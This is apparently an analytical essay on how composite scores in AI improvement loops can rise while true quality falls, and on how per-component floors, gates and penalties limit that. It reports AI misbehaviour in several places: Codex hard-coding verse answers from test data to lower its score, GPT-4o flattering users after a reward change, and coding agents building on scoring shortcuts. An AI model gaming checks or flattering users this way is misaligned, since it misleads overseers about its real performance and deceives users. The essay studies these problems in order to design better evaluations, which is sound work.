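| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the score and the true value rise together. Beyond 10, the score keeps rising while the true value falls, ending below its starting point.

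Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result under further assumptions: optimising an incomplete score eventually pushes the true value below any given level. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical where each attribute has diminishing returns. At least one missing attribute must also be able to fall very far. In the table, the missing attribute can't fall below zero, so the damage stops at 14.1. The system must also optimise the score as far as possible, whereas many improvement loops stop after a fixed number of rounds or at a target score. The theorem doesn't establish how soon the losses begin.

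In the model, small gains in the score near the starting point are gains in true value if the score contains the most sensitive attributes and the system lowers the others only as far as it needs to. An attribute's sensitivity is the value of a small increase divided by the resources that increase uses. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the lowest attribute is also the most sensitive. Working on the weakest attribute would therefore be the right rule if it covered all four. Revenue and engagement are the weakest until they reach 5. After that, diversity and well-being are the weakest, but the loop can't select them because it has no score for them.

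Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore recommend that people keep revising which attributes the score includes. They also show that if the system holds every missing attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. They concede that holding them all constant is hard when many attributes are missing and some are unknown.

### Losses over many rounds

Small losses in a component can add up if the loop keeps making the same trade. Suppose that in every round some component with a weight of 0.2 gains 8 points and accuracy, with a weight of 0.4, loses 3. The composite rises by 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, so the loop accepts the edit, and a 3-point drop in a single round is easy to mistake for measurement error. After ten such rounds, the composite of the original answer-writing system has risen from 69 to 73 and its accuracy has fallen from 80 to 50.

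The acceptance test does limit the total loss, but not by much. With a composite of C, component j is at its lowest possible level when all the others are at 100:

100 − (100 − C) / wⱼ

For accuracy and a composite of 69, the formula gives 22.5. A loop that never accepts a lower composite could therefore reduce accuracy from 80 to 22.5. For completeness, clarity and brevity, the formula gives a negative number, so any one of them could fall to zero. With completeness at zero and full marks on everything else, the composite would be 80, well above where it started.

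Losses outside the score can accumulate in the same way. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study loops in which an automated check decides whether an AI system may update itself. They construct a series of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one. The benchmark has an even number of tasks and a time limit, and it counts a task as solved only if the system answers correctly in time. The true score also counts correct answers that come late. The original system solves every task, but always too late. Each update makes one task fast and gives a wrong answer on another. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

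| Updates accepted | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With 2k tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. The check applies its own standard correctly, and the updates can be made without knowing how the check works. The loss goes unnoticed because it occurs after the time limit.

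The updates in this proof are artificial, since the programs deliberately wait before giving their late answers. The proof shows that such a series can exist, but not how often it occurs in practice. Still, optimising under a time limit could plausibly produce updates that gain fast answers to some questions and lose slow answers to others. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the limit for routine rounds and occasionally testing with a longer one, which would reveal the lost answers. They don't know how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted its updates to the schedule of these tests.

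### When does a better score guarantee better components?

Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024), in *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*, approach the problem from the side of the people who design scores. Their motivation is American hospital ratings, which condense a large number of performance metrics into a few figures. They want a score S with what they call the improvement property. If f and f′ are the lists of metrics before and after a change, then

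S(f′) ≥ S(f) should imply f′ ≥ f in every metric

A hospital that does at least as well on the score should do at least as well on every metric behind it. Whether this is possible depends on how the metrics are related. If deaths from pneumonia and deaths from COVID-19 always rise and fall together, either one can serve as the score for both. This doesn't work for pneumonia deaths and excessive antibiotic use, because in the paper's example improving one makes the other worse.

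Suppose a hospital loses one point on antibiotic use for every two points it gains on pneumonia deaths. With weight a on deaths and b on antibiotic use, this trade changes the weighted sum by 2a − b. If that is positive, the hospital can raise its score by overusing antibiotics. If it is negative, the hospital can raise its score by using fewer antibiotics and letting more patients die. If it is zero, neither change affects the score. No choice of weights gives the improvement property, so the agency has to publish both metrics.

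Kabra and colleagues prove how many scores an agency needs, given how its metrics are related. Their result implies that, under a mild condition on the data, a single weighted sum is enough only if no metric ever gets worse while another gets better. If the metrics can all vary independently, the agency needs as many scores as metrics. The accuracy, completeness, clarity and brevity of answers can vary fairly independently, so a developer who wanted the guarantee would have to check all four and reject any edit that lowered one. That rule would have blocked the brevity edit, but it would also block most other edits wherever components conflict, and every change in the antibiotics example.

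A single weighted sum does achieve a weaker aim. If all its weights are positive, a hospital with the highest possible total can't improve any metric without making another worse, a state economists call Pareto-optimal. But a Pareto-optimal state can still be unbalanced. In the antibiotics example, every possible state is Pareto-optimal, including the one with the most deaths.

Even a full set of scores covers only the metrics its designers chose. Kabra and colleagues cite the education researcher Daniel Koretz's account of PacifiCare, a healthcare company that in 2003 gave hospitals incentives to perform certain procedures. Several metrics that the scheme left out got worse.

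## Where has a measured score risen while quality fell?

In each of the six cases below, a measured score looks good while some quality behind it gets worse or fails to improve. Nobody in these cases followed the weakest-first rule, so they can't establish how often that rule does damage. The closest to an improvement loop is an experiment in which two coding agents kept a change to a program only if a composite error fell. The cases differ in whether the loss showed up in any sub-score, which largely determines whether a floor could have caught it.

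### A loss that the sub-scores recorded

Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite its advice to rice farmers ten times. The model started from a chart of the factors that best predicted yields on 28 fields in Fukushima, Japan. In each round it looked for gaps in its previous version, wrote code for further analyses and revised the advice.

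Twelve crop scientists and a panel of 14 language-model judges then marked all eleven versions on a 7-point scale for each of seven criteria, which were specificity, clarity, conciseness, practicality, relevance to the context, attention to cost and scientific credibility. The evaluators saw the versions in random order and didn't know which round each came from. The composite was the unweighted average of the seven marks.

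| Panel | First version | Highest average | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| Language-model judges | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

Both panels thought the advice improved at first and then declined. But from the first version to the last, the judges' average rose by 0.40 while the scientists' average fell by 1.04.

One of the judges' sub-scores, conciseness, fell from 5.93 to 5.14. The average still rose by 0.40, so the other six criteria must have gained about 3.6 points in total. A floor half a point below the starting conciseness score would have rejected the last version, but a floor a full point below it would have accepted it.

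A fixed minimum mark would have been harder to set, because the judges' marks were 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the scientists', depending on the criterion. On the judges' marks, the last version would have met a minimum of 5 out of 7 for conciseness, although the scientists gave it 2.33.

Marks for attention to cost rose in both panels, even though the farm's data contained no economic variables. By round 8 the model was running financial risk simulations, and by round 10 it had produced 93 charts. In round 9 it examined whether the extra analysis helped farmers, then continued adding analysis. A floor under the cost mark would have been useless because the mark was rising. The scientists' marks for credibility and practicality fell in the later rounds, so floors on those could have helped if scientists had marked every round.

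The researchers attribute this to early versions containing too little analysis and later ones burying the useful advice under length and abstraction. They recommend stopping after three or four rounds. The study is weaker evidence against improvement loops than it seems from its figures, because the agent never saw the marks and had no rule for keeping or reverting a version. A loop that kept whichever version had the judges' highest average would have ended with the version from round 4, one round after the scientists' favourite.

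That would have depended on using a whole panel of judges. The best single judge placed the peak within one round of the scientists' peak on seven of the eight series of marks (one for each of the seven criteria and one for their average). The worst judge, which was the same model that had written the advice, did so on only one. The study covers one farm and one writing model, and nobody has tested whether farmers who follow the advice harvest more rice.

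### Losses that had no sub-score

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Bing's managers wanted more of both, since two of their main long-term goals were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

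Kohavi and colleagues explain that users had to search again because the first results were bad, and clicked on more advertisements because these had become more relevant by comparison. Nobody was trying to raise a score in this case, but a loop that accepted changes based on these two numbers would have kept the bug. The researchers expect that users would eventually have moved to a competitor, much as customers leave a shop that raises its prices.

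The number of queries per user is a product of two quantities that a search engine should want to move in opposite directions:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a stretch of activity that starts with a query and ends with 30 minutes of inactivity. Satisfied users should come back more often and need fewer queries each time. If sessions per user fell by 3% and queries per session rose by 14%, queries per user, the product of the two, would still rise by 10.6% and look like success. A drop in queries per session can also mean that some users gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore want to reduce queries per session only if users complete their task, and they treat sessions per user as the key number to increase.

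They want revenue to increase without harming measures such as sessions per user, which amounts to a floor. A later textbook chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*, instead describes Bing's criterion as weighing revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience. Weighing them again allows gains in revenue or user experience to offset losses in the other.

Kohavi and colleagues don't report what happened to sessions per user in the faulty experiment. A floor on that measure would have caught the bug only if users had visited less often during the experiment.

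OpenAI faced a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI trains such models with a weighted mixture of reward signals, which rate answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them.

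The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI has not published the weights, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the mechanism. If a flattering answer loses 10 points on the main signal and gains 15 on user ratings, weighting the two signals 0.8 and 0.2 lowers its overall score by 5 points. Weighting them equally raises the score by 2.5 points, so training starts to encourage flattery.

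Each change in OpenAI's update had looked beneficial on its own. Tests of the combined update also generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against favourable numbers, and it decided to release the update. After monitoring the released model for two days, OpenAI recognised the sycophancy and began restoring the previous version.

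OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI blamed several changes in combination and described this as an early assessment. It is therefore unclear how much the user ratings contributed on their own.

None of the existing launch checks measured sycophancy, so a floor on them could not have targeted it. A floor on the main reward signal during training might have limited the damage, but only if flattery lowered that signal by more than the floor allowed. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did. The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

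### Good sub-scores with less behind them

Nobody had a score for the quality that fell in the Bing and GPT-4o cases. The three cases below did have sub-scores, but they overstated the quality they were meant to measure.

By June 2009, Clemson University had climbed from 38th in 2001 to 22nd among public research universities in the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, Inside Higher Ed reported. Catherine Watt, who had headed Clemson's institutional research, told a conference that month that the university had tried to influence "every possible indicator to the greatest extent possible". It therefore didn't concentrate on its weakest indicator. Watt said the easiest gains came from class sizes.

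One indicator was the share of classes with fewer than 20 students. Clemson tried to bring classes of 20 to 25 down to 18 or 19, but would let a class of 55 grow to 70. This can raise the indicator while putting most students in larger classes. Suppose three classes have 22 students each and a fourth has 55. If four students move from each of the three smaller classes to the large one, the share of classes below 20 rises from zero to three quarters. The average class still has about 30 students, but the average student is now in a class of 45 instead of 37, because more students are in the large class.

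Clemson also encouraged alumni to give as little as $5, because the ranking counted the share of alumni who donated. Watt said that Clemson's officials rated every other university's programmes below average in the magazine's reputation survey. That survey made up 25% of the total score, according to Pope (2009), in *Clemson official*.

Participants dispute much of this. Mother Jones (2009) reported that Clemson denied manipulating its rank. The magazine that publishes the ranking said that it drops a few of the highest and lowest survey scores to keep strategic voting from affecting the results. Clemson's president defended his high rating of his own university in the Washington Examiner's *Clemson president gives low grade to other schools*, saying that its undergraduate experience was better than anyone else's. Watt later said that reports had missed the point of her talk. She had also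 explained that Clemson's apparent trick of adding benefits to its reported salaries only brought its figures into line with the ranking's rules.

Whether education at Clemson got worse is also debatable. First-year retention rose from 82% to 89% and the graduation rate from 72% to 78%, and Watt said that many of the changes had helped students. But Clemson had also become more selective, and better-prepared students would probably raise both rates even if the teaching stayed the same.

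The clearer harm was to people whose interests the ranking did not measure. *Rankings* (Myers, 2009) summarises a newspaper report that fewer than 10% of undergraduates were the first in their family to go to college and that tuition had doubled in ten years. Access and affordability were not among the indicators that Watt described. A floor on the share of small classes would not have protected students in the large ones either.

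Google's testing tool Lighthouse gives web pages a performance score from 0 to 100, a weighted composite of six measurements of how quickly a page appears, settles and responds. Tune The Web's *Making the slowest "fast" page* explains how a developer deliberately built a page that feels slow but scores 100, with every sub-score nearly perfect. Another developer, Manuel Matuzović, had already built a deliberately inaccessible site with a perfect Lighthouse accessibility score.

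The slow page first draws its text in the same colour as the background. Lighthouse counts the text as loaded and finishes its test, and the page makes the text visible ten seconds later. Speed Index, one of the six measurements, produced an error when nothing appeared on the screen, so the developer added a full stop too small for most people to notice.

The developer then cut the delay to half a second, so that the text appeared while the test was still running. Only Speed Index, which has 15% of the weight, detected the delay. In the original version, none of the six measurements did, so the page would have passed even a demanding floor on each one. A second set of Google measurements, designed for data from real visits, also failed to detect that the text was invisible when the developer ran it in a browser. New measures help little if they use the same definition of when a page has loaded.

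The developer thinks such pages are extremely unlikely in practice, since making one requires building a fast page and then slowing it down. The demonstration shows that a page can be bad even when all its sub-scores are good, but it provides no evidence about how often this happens.

Coding agents have exploited a score in a less artificial setting. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex a real task from an application that helps people memorise the Quran. Each agent had to write a program that identifies the verses in an automatic transcript of a recitation and splits the transcript by verse. The score was the sum of three errors: wrong verses, words assigned to the wrong verse, and failures to reject recordings that weren't recitations. Each agent revised its program repeatedly and kept a change only if the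 total fell.

Over three runs each, Claude Code had an average error of 0.078 and Codex had 0.007. Much of this difference came from memorisation. Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into each program, many of them answers for particular recordings in the test data, while Claude Code's programs contained none. Two of the Codex programs scored better than the official answers, which had an error of about 0.008 because two recordings were labelled inconsistently.

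The researchers then repeated the experiment with a final test on held-out recordings, which the agents could not use to improve their score. They also told the agents about this test, stopped showing them the expected answers and prevented each run from reading the others' work. Codex no longer memorised answers, and its large lead in the visible score disappeared. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, they can't tell which change stopped the memorisation.

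On the held-out recordings, Codex had the lower error in identifying and splitting verses (0.085 against 0.121), so the agent that had exploited the score more had also found the better general method. Its one disadvantage was failing to reject a recording that wasn't a recitation. A floor on that third error could have caught this, but only 4 of the 258 recordings in the dataset were of this kind, so a single mistake would decide whether a program passed.

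Quality did not fall in this case. The best program had about a tenth of the error of the hand-built software it was meant to replace, and it now runs in the application. The first experiment had a smaller problem, in that part of the gain in score came from memorised answers. Floors on the three visible errors could not have exposed this, because memorising answers lowers an error just as a better method does.

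The same pattern occurs in other tests of coding agents. *SpecBench* (2026) covers three models and counts a case as exploitation when the visible score improves but a hidden measure of real performance doesn't. It reports that once an agent finds such a shortcut, later rounds often build on it. A keep-or-revert rule makes this more likely because it keeps the shortcut as the starting point for the next change.

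### Which losses could a floor have caught?

In the table, a floor counts as able to catch a loss only if the loss lowered a sub-score that people already had.

| Case | What people tried to raise | What rose or looked better | What got worse | Who found out, and how | Could a floor have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming advice | Quality of the advice, without showing the agent any marks | Judges' average, from 4.78 to 5.18 | Scientists' average, from 3.68 to 2.64 | Researchers, by asking crop scientists | Yes, on the judges' conciseness mark, with a margin below 0.8 points |
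| Bing fault | Nothing, since the cause was a bug | Queries per user by over 10%, revenue per user by over 30% | Search results | Microsoft's researchers, by analysing a surprising experiment | Not on queries or revenue; possibly on sessions per user |
| GPT-4o update | A mixture of rewards, including user ratings | Results of user trials, without published figures | Honesty towards users, whom the model flattered | Some testers had doubts; OpenAI confirmed the problem after release | Not at launch, because no check measured sycophancy |
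| Clemson University | Every ranking indicator it could influence | Rank, from 38th to 22nd | Size of large classes and access for poorer students, though the overall effect is disputed | A staff member, who described the methods at a conference | No, the indicators she described didn't cover these losses |
| Slow web page | Lighthouse performance score | Score of 100 | Time until readers could see the text | The developer, who built the page to test the tool | No, all six sub-scores were nearly perfect |
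| Coding agents | Sum of three errors | Codex's error fell to 0.007, against 0.078 for Claude Code | Nothing, but part of the gain was memorisation | Researchers, by counting verse numbers in the programs | Not on the visible recordings |

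## How do per-component floors work, and what forms do they take?

A floor adds a condition to the improvement loop's task. Without floors, the loop looks for the version with the highest composite. With floors, it looks for the highest composite among the versions in which every component reaches its minimum. If fᵢ is the floor for component i, the problem is to

maximise w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

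subject to sᵢ ≥ fᵢ for every component i

Suppose the developers of the answer-writing system set an accuracy floor of 78. The loop then rejects the edit that shortened the answers, because it lowered accuracy from 80 to 74.

A smaller cut can still pass. If the edit's effects are proportional to the number of words removed, cutting 67 words instead of 200 lowers accuracy only to 78 and raises the composite by 1.0. After that, the loop can shorten the answers further only if accuracy doesn't fall.

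### How far components can fall

A floor limits a loss but doesn't forbid it. In the earlier example of fixed-length answers, 20 words add either 4 points of completeness or 1.5 points of accuracy. Suppose accuracy starts at 80 and completeness at 75, and each word moved from accuracy to completeness raises the composite by 0.01. Without a floor, the optimiser moves 125 words, which raises completeness to 100 and lowers accuracy to 70.6. With an accuracy floor of 78, it moves about 27 words and stops when accuracy has lost the 2 points that the floor allows.

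The general conditions for the best version explain this. Let cᵢ be the number of words that one more point of component i requires, which is 13.3 for accuracy and 5 for completeness. At the best version, a price μ per word and a price λᵢ for each floor, none of them negative, satisfy the following two equations for every component below 100:

wᵢ + λᵢ = μ × cᵢ

λᵢ × (sᵢ − fᵢ) = 0

Mathematicians call these the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. They describe an optimum under constraints if the problem is smooth and the constraints meet some technical requirements. *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions of the same kind for a training method that sets a floor for every action an AI system can take.

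The second equation means that a floor's shadow price is zero unless the component sits exactly on the floor. For two components above their floors, the first equation reduces to wᵢ / wⱼ = cᵢ / cⱼ, so they trade at the exchange rate set by the weights, as they would without floors. If clarity is at 70 and its floor is 60, the optimiser will give up 10 points of clarity for anything more than 10 points of completeness.

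When a component is at its floor, the optimiser treats it as if its weight were higher. The increase is what economists call the floor's shadow price, which is how much the best achievable composite falls when developers raise the floor by one point. In the example, completeness is above any floor, so a word is worth μ = 0.2 / 5 = 0.04 composite points. The shadow price of the accuracy floor is therefore 0.04 × 13.3 − 0.4 = 0.13, and the optimiser treats accuracy as if its weight were 0.53 instead of 0.4. A floor of 70 would have a shadow price of zero, because the optimiser keeps accuracy at 70.6 even without a floor.

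An optimiser is likely to use the room a limit leaves. In *CAPO*, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite the instructions of AI customer-service agents so that the agents completed more tasks. They capped how often the agents asked for a human, excess tool calls and the length of the instructions. These upper limits work like floors with the sign reversed. The instructions started at 300 characters, with a limit of 5,000, and ended at between 2,960 and 4,980 across six combinations of model and type of customer service. In the case with 4,980, excess tool calls also ended just inside their limit, at 104.9% against 105%.

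The same happens when developers loosen a limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method for training language models to be helpful under a limit on harm. With a looser limit, the trained model scored higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness.

### Why another kind of average doesn't replace a floor

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the exploitation of a combined reward as a property of the combination and not of any single component. That makes it tempting to look for a better way of combining scores. The geometric mean and the minimum both limit compensation, so either might seem to make floors unnecessary. But both approve the brevity edit more strongly than the weighted average does:

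| Rule | Before | After | The edit passes as long as accuracy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 69.0 | 72.0 | above 66.5 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 66.9 | 71.7 | above 62.4 |
| Minimum | 40 | 60 | above 40 |
| Weighted average with an accuracy floor | 69.0 | Rejected | at least 78 |

The geometric mean and the minimum protect weak components, but accuracy was the strongest component. With the minimum, accuracy could have fallen from 80 to 41 without lowering the composite score, because 41 is still higher than the old brevity score.

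da Silva Vieira and colleagues therefore treat respect for lower limits as a separate requirement from limited compensation, and note that the geometric mean doesn't enforce such limits as hard constraints. They compare methods on ten fictional countries with scores from 0 to 1. Country C has 0 on both environmental components but at least 0.70 on life expectancy, education and income. Its plain average of 0.47 beats the 0.44 of country J, which has no score below 0.19.

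One of their methods includes a veto that excludes any country with an environmental score below 0.2, which removes country C. The veto covers only the environmental components, so it doesn't remove country I, which has full marks on the environment and 0 on life expectancy, education and income. The geometric mean would give both countries a score of zero, so it can work like a floor at the bottom of the scale. It doesn't work like one when a component falls from 80 to 74, because both scores are far above zero.

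### Forms of floor

Developers can enforce a minimum in several ways. Applied to accuracy, they treat the brevity edit as follows:

| Form | Rule | Result for the edit | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor | Accuracy must be at least 78 | Rejected | A fall from 80 to 78 |
| No-regression floor | Accuracy may be at most 2 points below a reference version | Rejected | The same fall, and more if the reference changes |
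| Cap on the total | If accuracy is below 78, the composite can't exceed 65 | Rejected, because the composite falls to 65 | Further losses of accuracy once the cap applies |
| Gate | If accuracy is below 78, the other components earn nothing | Rejected, because the composite falls to 29.6 | A fall from 80 to 78 |
| All-or-none scoring | An answer counts only if it reaches the minimum on every component | Depends on how many answers still pass | Worse failures in answers that fail anyway |
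| Strict priority order | Other components matter only if accuracy is equal | Rejected | Any loss elsewhere for a tiny gain in accuracy |
| Adaptive penalty | Points below 78 cost more the longer the breach lasts | Accepted at first, then rejected | Temporary breaches |

With a no-regression floor, the choice of reference version can matter more than the margin. Suppose accuracy starts at 80 and each new version may score at most 2 points below the reference. If the reference is always the original version, accuracy can't fall below 78. But if each accepted version becomes the new reference, accuracy can drop 2 points every round and could fall to 60 after ten rounds.

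A cap works only if it is low enough. With a cap of 70 instead of 65, the edited version would score 70, still higher than the original 69, so the loop would keep the edit. A cap also removes the penalty for further losses. Under the cap of 65, accuracy could fall from 74 to 56.5 before the composite changed.

**Gates.** *StructReward* (2026), a method for training AI systems to reason about images and text, uses a gate so that partial credit can't make up for a wrong answer. With F for correct format, A for a correct final answer, P for steps that match a reference solution and K for consistency between the steps and the answer, the reward is

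0.10 F + 0.25 A + 0.75 A × P × (1 + 0.15 K)

A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Because A multiplies the credit for steps, a wrong answer gets at most 0.10, and a correct one in the right format gets at least 0.35. Without that multiplication, a wrong answer with perfect steps could get 0.96.

A gate on a continuous score makes the composite drop sharply at the threshold. If the brevity edit had left accuracy at 78, the composite would be 73.6, but at 77.9 it would be about 31. Some developers use a gradual gate instead. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes one for a system that reads text from page images. When the output is too short, a multiplier reduces the credit for seven content scores. The multiplier never falls below 0.3, so even a very short output keeps some of its content credit. The developers don't also subtract a penalty for short outputs, because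 then an empty output could get a higher reward than one with half the page.

Gates can also have side effects in training. *Think Twice* (2026) analyses a reward for mathematical and other reasoning that gives 0 to a wrong answer, 1 to a correct answer of at most median length and 0.5 to a longer correct answer, so a short wrong answer never scores higher than a long correct one. But training compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. If 12 of the 16 answers in a group are correct and half of those are short, the average is 9 / 16 = 0.56. The long correct answers are then below average, and training makes them less likely. This happens whenever more than two thirds of the answers are correct. *Think Twice* proposes treating below-average correct answers as neutral.

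**All-or-none scoring.** American health authorities use all-or-none scoring for hospitals and doctors. *Composite Measures for Accountability Programs* (2022), guidance from CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid insurance programmes, defines the score as the share of patients who received every item of care for which they were eligible. One such measure for diabetes requires controlled blood sugar and blood pressure, statin use, no tobacco and, for some patients, aspirin or a similar drug. If five items each reach 90% of patients independently, only 59% of patients receive all five.

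CMS recommends all-or-none scoring where completing only some of the items brings no benefit. It cites a study in which hospitals' all-or-none score for preventing infections after surgery was associated with fewer infections, while scores on the individual items were not. However, a provider who achieves four items out of five gets the same score as one who achieves none. Measurement errors also have a larger effect. If every patient receives all five items but the records miss one item for 10% of patients, the average of the five item scores falls by 2 percentage points and the all-or-none score falls by 10.

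An improvement loop has a similar difficulty, because an edit that repairs three of four faults in an answer doesn't raise the score. HoneyHive's *Composite Evaluators*, the documentation of a tool for testing AI systems, describes a rule that gives credit for some partial progress. Developers put yes-or-no checks in order, and the score is the number passed before the first failure. For example, the checks might be, in order, whether an answer is free of personal data, is factually correct, follows the guidelines and has citations. An answer that fails only the guidelines check gets 2, because the citations check comes after it.

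Under a **strict priority order**, the loop compares versions on the most important component and uses the next only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that even an infinitesimal gain in the first objective outweighs a large gain in the second under such an order, and that no single number can represent it. If accuracy comes first, the loop will accept a 0.1-point gain in accuracy even if completeness falls from 75 to 30. Measured scores rarely tie exactly, so lower-priority components may hardly ever affect the choice.

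*SPA* (2025), which puts harmlessness before helpfulness when training language models, also describes a strict solution as too computationally demanding and approximates it. A common compromise adds a threshold to each priority. The loop first keeps all versions with accuracy of at least 78, then chooses among them by their scores on the next component. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes this method for agents that must obey norms, and acknowledges that the threshold may be somewhat arbitrary. According to *LPPG-RL* (2025), some existing methods also need repeated tuning, because suitable thresholds depend on the scale of the rewards.

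**Adaptive penalties.** The last form turns the shadow price into part of the score. For the accuracy floor, the loop maximises

composite + λ × (accuracy − 78)

and after each round adds β × (78 − accuracy) to λ, without letting it fall below zero. The penalty grows while accuracy is below 78 and shrinks while it is above. Training methods based on this idea, which mathematicians call the Lagrangian method, often keep fixed weights for the ordinary objectives and adjust only the multipliers of the constrained ones, as in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026). Developers then don't have to guess the right penalty beforehand.

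If only the original and the edited version are available, β is 0.1 and λ starts at zero, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | λ | Score of original | Score of edited version | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 69.0 | 72.0 | Edited |
| 2 | 0.4 | 69.8 | 70.4 | Edited |
| 3 | 0.8 | 70.6 | 68.8 | Original |
| 4 | 0.6 | 70.2 | 69.6 | Original |
| 5 | 0.4 | 69.8 | 70.4 | Edited |

From round 3 on, the loop repeats two rounds with the original version and one with the edited version. Accuracy averages exactly 78 over each cycle, but one round in three is 4 points below the floor. Developers who stop the loop on that round will release a version that breaches the floor, so they should check the version's own accuracy against the floor before release.

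*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when a limit is breached. In the example, the loop keeps the original only if the penalty exceeds 0.75 per missing point of accuracy, because gains on other components would outweigh a smaller one.

### Paying only for joint success

*Adverse specialization* (MacDonald and Marx, 2001) studies the incentive behind all-or-none scoring. In its model, tasks compete for the worker's effort, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's, but the employer benefits most when the tasks succeed together. The best contract makes the worker see the tasks as complements too, by giving large rewards only for success on several of them.

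An example with invented figures shows why. The easy task takes effort worth $20 to the worker, and the hard one takes effort worth $60. If the employer pays $50 for each success, the worker does only the easy task and gains $30, because doing both would gain only $20 ($100 in pay minus $80 of effort). If the employer instead pays $100 for both successes and nothing for just one, doing both still gains $20, but doing only the easy task loses $20.

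The employer doesn't need to know which task the worker finds easy. This is useful because only the worker knows this in MacDonald and Marx's model, as Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) explain in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. With separate payments, the employer would have to offer at least $60 for each task, or $120 in total, to be sure of getting both.

MacDonald and Marx find that the best pay typically doesn't rise steadily with the number of successes, so a worker may get no more for one success than for none, or even less. That discourages specialising, but it also hurts a worker who tries both tasks and is unlucky in one. If each task succeeds 80% of the time, both succeed only 64% of the time. The bonus would have to rise to $125 just to cover the effort, and the worker would go unpaid in 36% of cases.

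Ederer and colleagues study a setting with more than two outcomes per task, where they consider the best contract of this kind too difficult to work out. They instead keep a simple weighted sum but randomly choose which task gets the higher weight, without telling the worker in advance. A risk-averse worker then divides effort more evenly. They prove that the method loses its advantage if the worker is not risk-averse enough. An improvement loop that maximises its expected composite is risk-neutral, so random weights would affect it the same way as their average.

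### Average performance and single outputs

An accuracy score of 78 is usually an average over many answers, so good answers can also make up for bad ones within a single component. If 90 of 100 answers score 85 for accuracy and 10 score 15, the average is 78, and accuracy still meets its floor even though one answer in ten is nearly worthless.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They study language models that learn from human preferences to be helpful, while a separate model rates the harm in each answer. A rating of zero or less counts as safe. In their example, one answer is rated −10 and another +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero on average harm even though the second answer is unsafe.

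They distinguish a model that is safe on average from one for which every answer is safe. The second condition is stricter, since a model that meets it always meets the first. To train towards it, they replace each harm rating C with

max(C, 0)

before averaging. The very safe answer then counts as 0 instead of −10, the average becomes +2.5, and the only way to bring it down to zero is to make the second answer safe.

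One test started with a model whose average harm was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the limit on the average did not make the model safer, because it already met that limit. Training with the stricter version reduced the number of unsafe answers.

Peng and colleagues concede that finding a model whose every answer is safe is notoriously difficult, if not impossible, and aim for nearly all answers to be safe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* keeps its condition on the average, arguing that a condition on each answer would make training brittle by making it depend on the single worst case among all possible responses. A trained model can still violate a condition on the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF, which limits average harm, offers no formal guarantee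 of how likely the trained model is to stay within the limit, and proposes a method that does.

Developers can also limit the share of bad outputs, for example by requiring that at most 2% of answers score below 50 for accuracy. Dong and colleagues allow for such limits by scoring each output 1 if it is a breach and 0 if not, so that the average is the breach rate. Such a limit stops excellent answers from offsetting terrible ones, but it treats an accuracy score of 49 the same as a zero.

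Separate floors also don't ensure that the same answers meet all of them. If 80% of answers are accurate enough and 80% are complete enough, the share that are both can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. All-or-none scoring measures that share directly.

### When the floors can't all be met

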